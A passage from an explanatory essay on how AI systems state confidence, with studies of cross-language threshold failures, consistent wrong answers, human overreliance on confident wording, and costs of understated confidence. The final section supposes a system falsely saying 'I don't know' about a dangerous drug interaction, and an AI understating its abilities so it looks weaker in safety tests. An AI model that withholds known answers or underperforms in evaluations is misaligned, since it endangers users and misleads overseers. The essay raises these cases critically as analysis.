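Even a change in a prompt's wording can invalidate a threshold. When the researchers switched Qwen to a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning, the old threshold let through 20.3% errors. Recalibrating on the new prompt cut this to 6.7%, but also cut the share of questions answered from 67.4% to 36.0%. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which uses conformal risk control to check translations of plain instructions into formal logic, also notes that the method does not protect against a shift in the data.

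### A threshold set in English

Developers often tune a system in English and release it everywhere, so testing it in other languages is realistic. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fitted thresholds on English questions to allow 5% errors, then applied them to eleven other languages. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the six models they could assess had error rates of 2.3% to 5.1% in English but 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French, even though both languages have plenty of training text. Error rates were higher still in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu.

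The same procedure failed differently on requests to a voice assistant. Error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models answered fewer requests. One model, Jev, answered 46.8% of requests in English and 10.8% in Swahili. A developer who monitored only the error rate would have missed this drop.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured what share of questions a model could answer in 16 African languages without exceeding its own English error rate. On AfriMMLU, a set of translated school and university exam questions, the average for seven models was 7.6%. Adjusting the confidence values for each language improved calibration but left this share unchanged, because the answers stayed in the same order of confidence. The share was low because confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones less reliably in the African languages (AUROC 0.60) than in English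 (0.82). Part of this gap reflects harder questions rather than worse self-knowledge, since the models' confidence also ranked their answers poorly on the English questions they found hardest.

### Answers that are wrong every time

These failures raise the question of what a model bases its confidence on when it faces unfamiliar material. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option.

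Training appeared to work very well. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. Afterwards, a small component that took the models' internal state as input predicted accuracy with a correlation of 0.73.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers. If *H* is the entropy of the probabilities a model gives to *M* options, consistency is

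1 − *H* / ln *M*.

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical topics left out of training, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its true accuracy was often far lower.

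The difference seems to depend on how far the test questions are from the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training set had included harder ones. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model learns from experience how well it does on familiar kinds of question, and elsewhere relies on how consistent its answers are. This is still useful, because consistent answers are more often right.

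Checking whether a model answers consistently is least useful above a high threshold. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model gives the same right answer every time to 700, varying answers to 280, and the same wrong answer every time to 20. A threshold based on consistency removes the 280 and leaves 720 answers, of which 2.8% are wrong. Raising the threshold or asking each question ten times can't lower that figure, because the model never varies its answers to those 720 questions. A reviewer would have caught the errors among the varying answers anyway. People will act on the 20 consistent errors, so a target for high confidence has to be judged mainly by how well it deals with them.

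The study covered small models that answered without reasoning first, and larger models may estimate their own reliability better. But stable errors are also common in other studies. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam five times. Their answers scored 0.86 for stability, where 1 means no change across the five attempts, but only 55% were right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, six frontier models guessed writers' ages. Three did no better than chance while stating an average confidence of 73% to 88%, and two of those three tended to repeat the same mistakes.

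Catching such errors takes information from outside the model, such as a reference work, a second system trained on different data, or marked answers. The results from Yax and colleagues suggest that the marked answers should come from the field where people will use the system. Training on marked answers about drug doses may teach a model which doses it gets wrong, but training on general science probably won't. For the same reason, a hospital has to keep checking a random sample of the confident answers its own nurses receive, because it can't rely on a developer's test of general medical knowledge. At 20 answers a day, checking 2,995 takes 150 days, and the count starts again if the developer updates the model during that time.

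## What understated confidence costs the people who rely on it

The case for making only confident claims reliable depends on people acting on confident answers and checking hedged ones. If they do, a system that hedges too often only causes them some extra checking. There is better experimental evidence that people act on confident answers than that they check hedged ones.

### How far people follow strong wording

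Most chatbots express confidence in words, not percentages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often people trust them. They prompted three models to answer 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and to include a phrase such as "I think" or "it is definitely". Human raters classified GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings did the same for the other models' phrases.

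When GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, used strong wording, 15.2% of its answers were wrong. The error rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Two Llama models did far worse, at 39% and 49% across languages.

To measure trust, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. With each question, they saw the start of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. They then chose whether to use the reply or look the answer up later. On average, people chose to use 65.4% of the strongly worded replies. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain replies without any such phrase.

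Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and someone follows it. For GPT-4o, that chance is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. It also assumes that people are as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one, which an experiment that hides the answers can't test.

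Bilingual speakers relied less on weak wording than on strong wording, which fits the one-sided view, but they were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount hedges in a language where hedging is routine. If that is right, users of a system that hedges on everything would learn to ignore its hedges, including the ones on its wrong answers. Users already have some reason to ignore hedges. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), earlier studies found that models' hedging words do not reliably reflect their internal confidence.

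Wrong answers can also change how people judge their own knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to say "I don't know", whether they asked for it or it appeared automatically. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people follow the advice less, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. If the system had declined to answer, they would at least have kept their own doubts. Because all the advice was wrong, the experiment shows how much harm a wrong answer can do but not how often such harm occurs.

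### Hedges on right answers

Whether a hedge helps depends on which answers it is attached to. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses and places one. The 210 participants read the exchanges and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, question it or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right.

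| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. For the fourth, they added the same hedge wherever the model's uncertainty was high. On these moves, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong (AUROC 0.5), and 13 of the 42 hedges based on it fell on right moves. People who saw those 13 moves with a hedge accepted 49% of them, while people who saw them without one accepted 87%.

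Compared with the description alone, the hedges from the answer key stopped people from accepting about 13 wrong moves in every hundred and led them to reject about two right ones. The model's own hedges stopped about four wrong moves and led people to reject about seven right ones. The model's hedges are therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move is more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. A target that penalises only overclaiming would ignore the seven rejected right moves. But the differences between the model's hedges and no hedges could be due to chance, and hedging has worked better elsewhere. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people agree with an AI less often but improved their accuracy, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers.

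A target that penalises only overclaiming would treat the seven lost moves as free.

### When the system gives no answer

Declining to answer can make people more receptive to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. People first chose an option, then saw any advice and could change their minds. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two random decisions, while the other group received advice every time. The advice was always sound, and both groups received it on the last two decisions.

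On those two decisions, the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of the AI's advice if it had withheld some earlier, and 38.2% if it hadn't. Everyone else accepted 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The self-rated experts who received constant advice had gradually become less likely to follow it. When their first choice was wrong, they accepted the advice 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. Acceptance did not fall among experts who had some advice withheld. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing every recommendation. The experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about two of the 15 percentage points.

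So abstention can have benefits beyond avoiding errors. But these acceptance rates leave out the two decisions people made without sound advice. Participants had also read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and nothing during the task revealed that it was abstaining at random.

People may also look elsewhere when an AI system says it doesn't know. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, most participants welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work, but one said they would turn to Google if they heard it repeatedly. If that person then found a wrong answer, it would not count among the AI system's errors.

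### Learning to correct for caution

A defender of one-sided targets can reply that people will learn to adjust for a system's caution, and in good conditions they do. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. After each of 50 judgments, people found out whether they had been correct.

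One version of the AI understated its confidence so much that answers given with about 25% confidence were right half the time. People judging this version were correct 62% of the time in the first ten trials and 88% in the last ten. Those judging a version without this understatement reached 86%.

However, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI just as well, improving from 55% to 87%, so excusing understated confidence because people can learn to correct for it would excuse overstated confidence too. Few people get 50 immediate corrections in real work, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that controlled experiments test cues that real conversations mix together.

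Understated confidence is easier to detect than overstated confidence, which is one practical reason to favour caution. A nurse who checks every dose the AI system hedges, and records the results, can see how often the hedge was unnecessary, but errors in the doses she didn't check may never be discovered.

### Analysts who knew more than they claimed

Some human forecasters also face more blame for one kind of mistake than for another. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10.

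The analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. They put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their AUROC was 0.94. But their probabilities were too close to 50%. Events happened more often than the analysts forecast when they had called them likely, and less often when they had called them unlikely.

Mandel and Barnes corrected this by raising the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and leaves 50% unchanged. The typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose the power using the same forecasts they tested it on, so the improvement may be slightly exaggerated. They advise other agencies to study their own records first. A simpler correction that kept to the analysts' scale did almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points, but it turned every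 90% into certainty, which would mislead a policy maker whenever one of those events did not happen.

Some evidence suggests that the analysts were protecting themselves. They understated their confidence more on topics that mattered more to policy makers, and on harder topics, where people are usually more overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. But analysts who wanted only to stay safe would have made many forecasts near 50%, and these analysts made few between 40% and 60%.

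Nobody recorded what the analysts privately believed, and there are more ordinary explanations for the understatement. The scale had no step between 9 and 10, so an analyst who was 97% sure but unwilling to claim certainty had to write 9. Managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented, which could have unintentionally pulled the numbers towards the middle. The cause is still unknown, but the understatement itself is well established, since *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, found it again in 2,013 forecasts.

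Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less bad than overconfidence in intelligence work. They also point out that policy makers may already read an underconfident agency's forecasts as stronger than they sound. If the agency then corrected its forecasts without telling policy makers, they would correct the forecasts again and end up overconfident.

### A 20% chance of rain

When the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, calculated this from 4,930 such forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. In effect, the channel stated 80% confidence in a dry day when it should have stated 94.5%. Someone who cancels her picnic whenever the forecast is 20% thinks she gives up four dry days for each wet one she avoids,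 but she gives up about 17.

The forecaster Nate Silver, in a passage quoted by Econlib, calls the bias deliberate. People curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but they treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Silver reports that Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest a different cause. The channel's forecasters edited a description such as "partly cloudy" instead of setting the percentage directly, and software adjusted the underlying numbers to fit. That software appears to have treated all chances below 30%, such as 5% and 20%, as nearly the same.

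If the channel deliberately shaded its forecasts, it did so only on days that were probably dry. Weighting missed rain more heavily at every probability, as an asymmetric squared loss does, would have multiplied the odds of rain by the same factor in every forecast. Raising 5.5% to 20% takes a factor of about 4.3, which would also raise a true 30% to 65%. But the near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

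The same-day bias also averaged 8.6 percentage points from April to September, compared with only 2.9 in the colder months. That fits the story about picnics, though the reason may be that summer rain is harder to forecast. Rose's remark is good evidence that the channel had a reason not to correct the bias, but weaker evidence that anyone created it on purpose.

### A $100 check

Suppose a reader pays $100 to check any answer that a system gives with stated confidence below 0.9. This threshold makes sense if an uncaught error costs $1,000 and checking catches every error, because the expected loss from an unchecked answer with a 0.9 chance of being right is then $100, the same as the price of the check. If the system states 0.8 confidence in every answer that has a 0.95 chance of being right, the reader pays $100 each time to avoid an expected loss of $50, so each understatement costs her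 $50 on average.

The table applies this to the thousand-question example. The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which the system reports every true 0.8 as 0.95.

| System | Checks | Cost of checks | Uncaught errors | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 600 | $60,000 | 20 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Reports 0.95 as 0.8 | 1,000 | $100,000 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Reports 0.8 as 0.95 | 300 | $30,000 | 80 | $80,000 | $110,000 |

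Underclaiming adds $20,000 to the accurate system's total here, compared with $30,000 for overclaiming. With the understating system, no errors go uncaught, but only because the reader checks all thousand answers, as she would if the system stated no confidence.

When an error costs more than $2,000, a check is worth buying even at 0.95 confidence, so the hedge is no longer wasteful. In the nurse's case an error costs far more than that, so she loses nothing when a system reports 0.95 as 0.8.

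*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A system assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. This separates them perfectly, but a reader whose bar for trusting an answer is 0.9 rejects them all. The paper's proposed measure of usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and takes the reader's bar into account. If half of the answers are right, the system still scores 0.9 at that bar, the same as a system that assigns 0.5 to everything, because rejecting a wrong answer counts nine times as much there as accepting a right one.

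### When "I don't know" is false

A needless check wastes money but still produces a right answer. A hedge can do more harm when it withholds a warning. Suppose a man asks whether he can take a new painkiller with his blood thinner. The system puts the chance of a dangerous interaction at 95%, but it was trained in a way that doesn't penalize claiming low confidence, so it replies that it doesn't know. The pharmacy is closed and his back hurts, so he takes both drugs.

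"I don't know" is a claim that the system has no answer likely enough to be worth giving. This system had one, so its reply was false. The message "No advice available" in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues was also false, because sound advice was available each time. An evaluator can detect this by making the system answer anyway, but the man with the painkiller sees only the refusal.

An AI system that understates its confidence in its answers could also understate what it knows or can do. It would then look weaker in safety tests than it is, and its developers might release it with too few safeguards.
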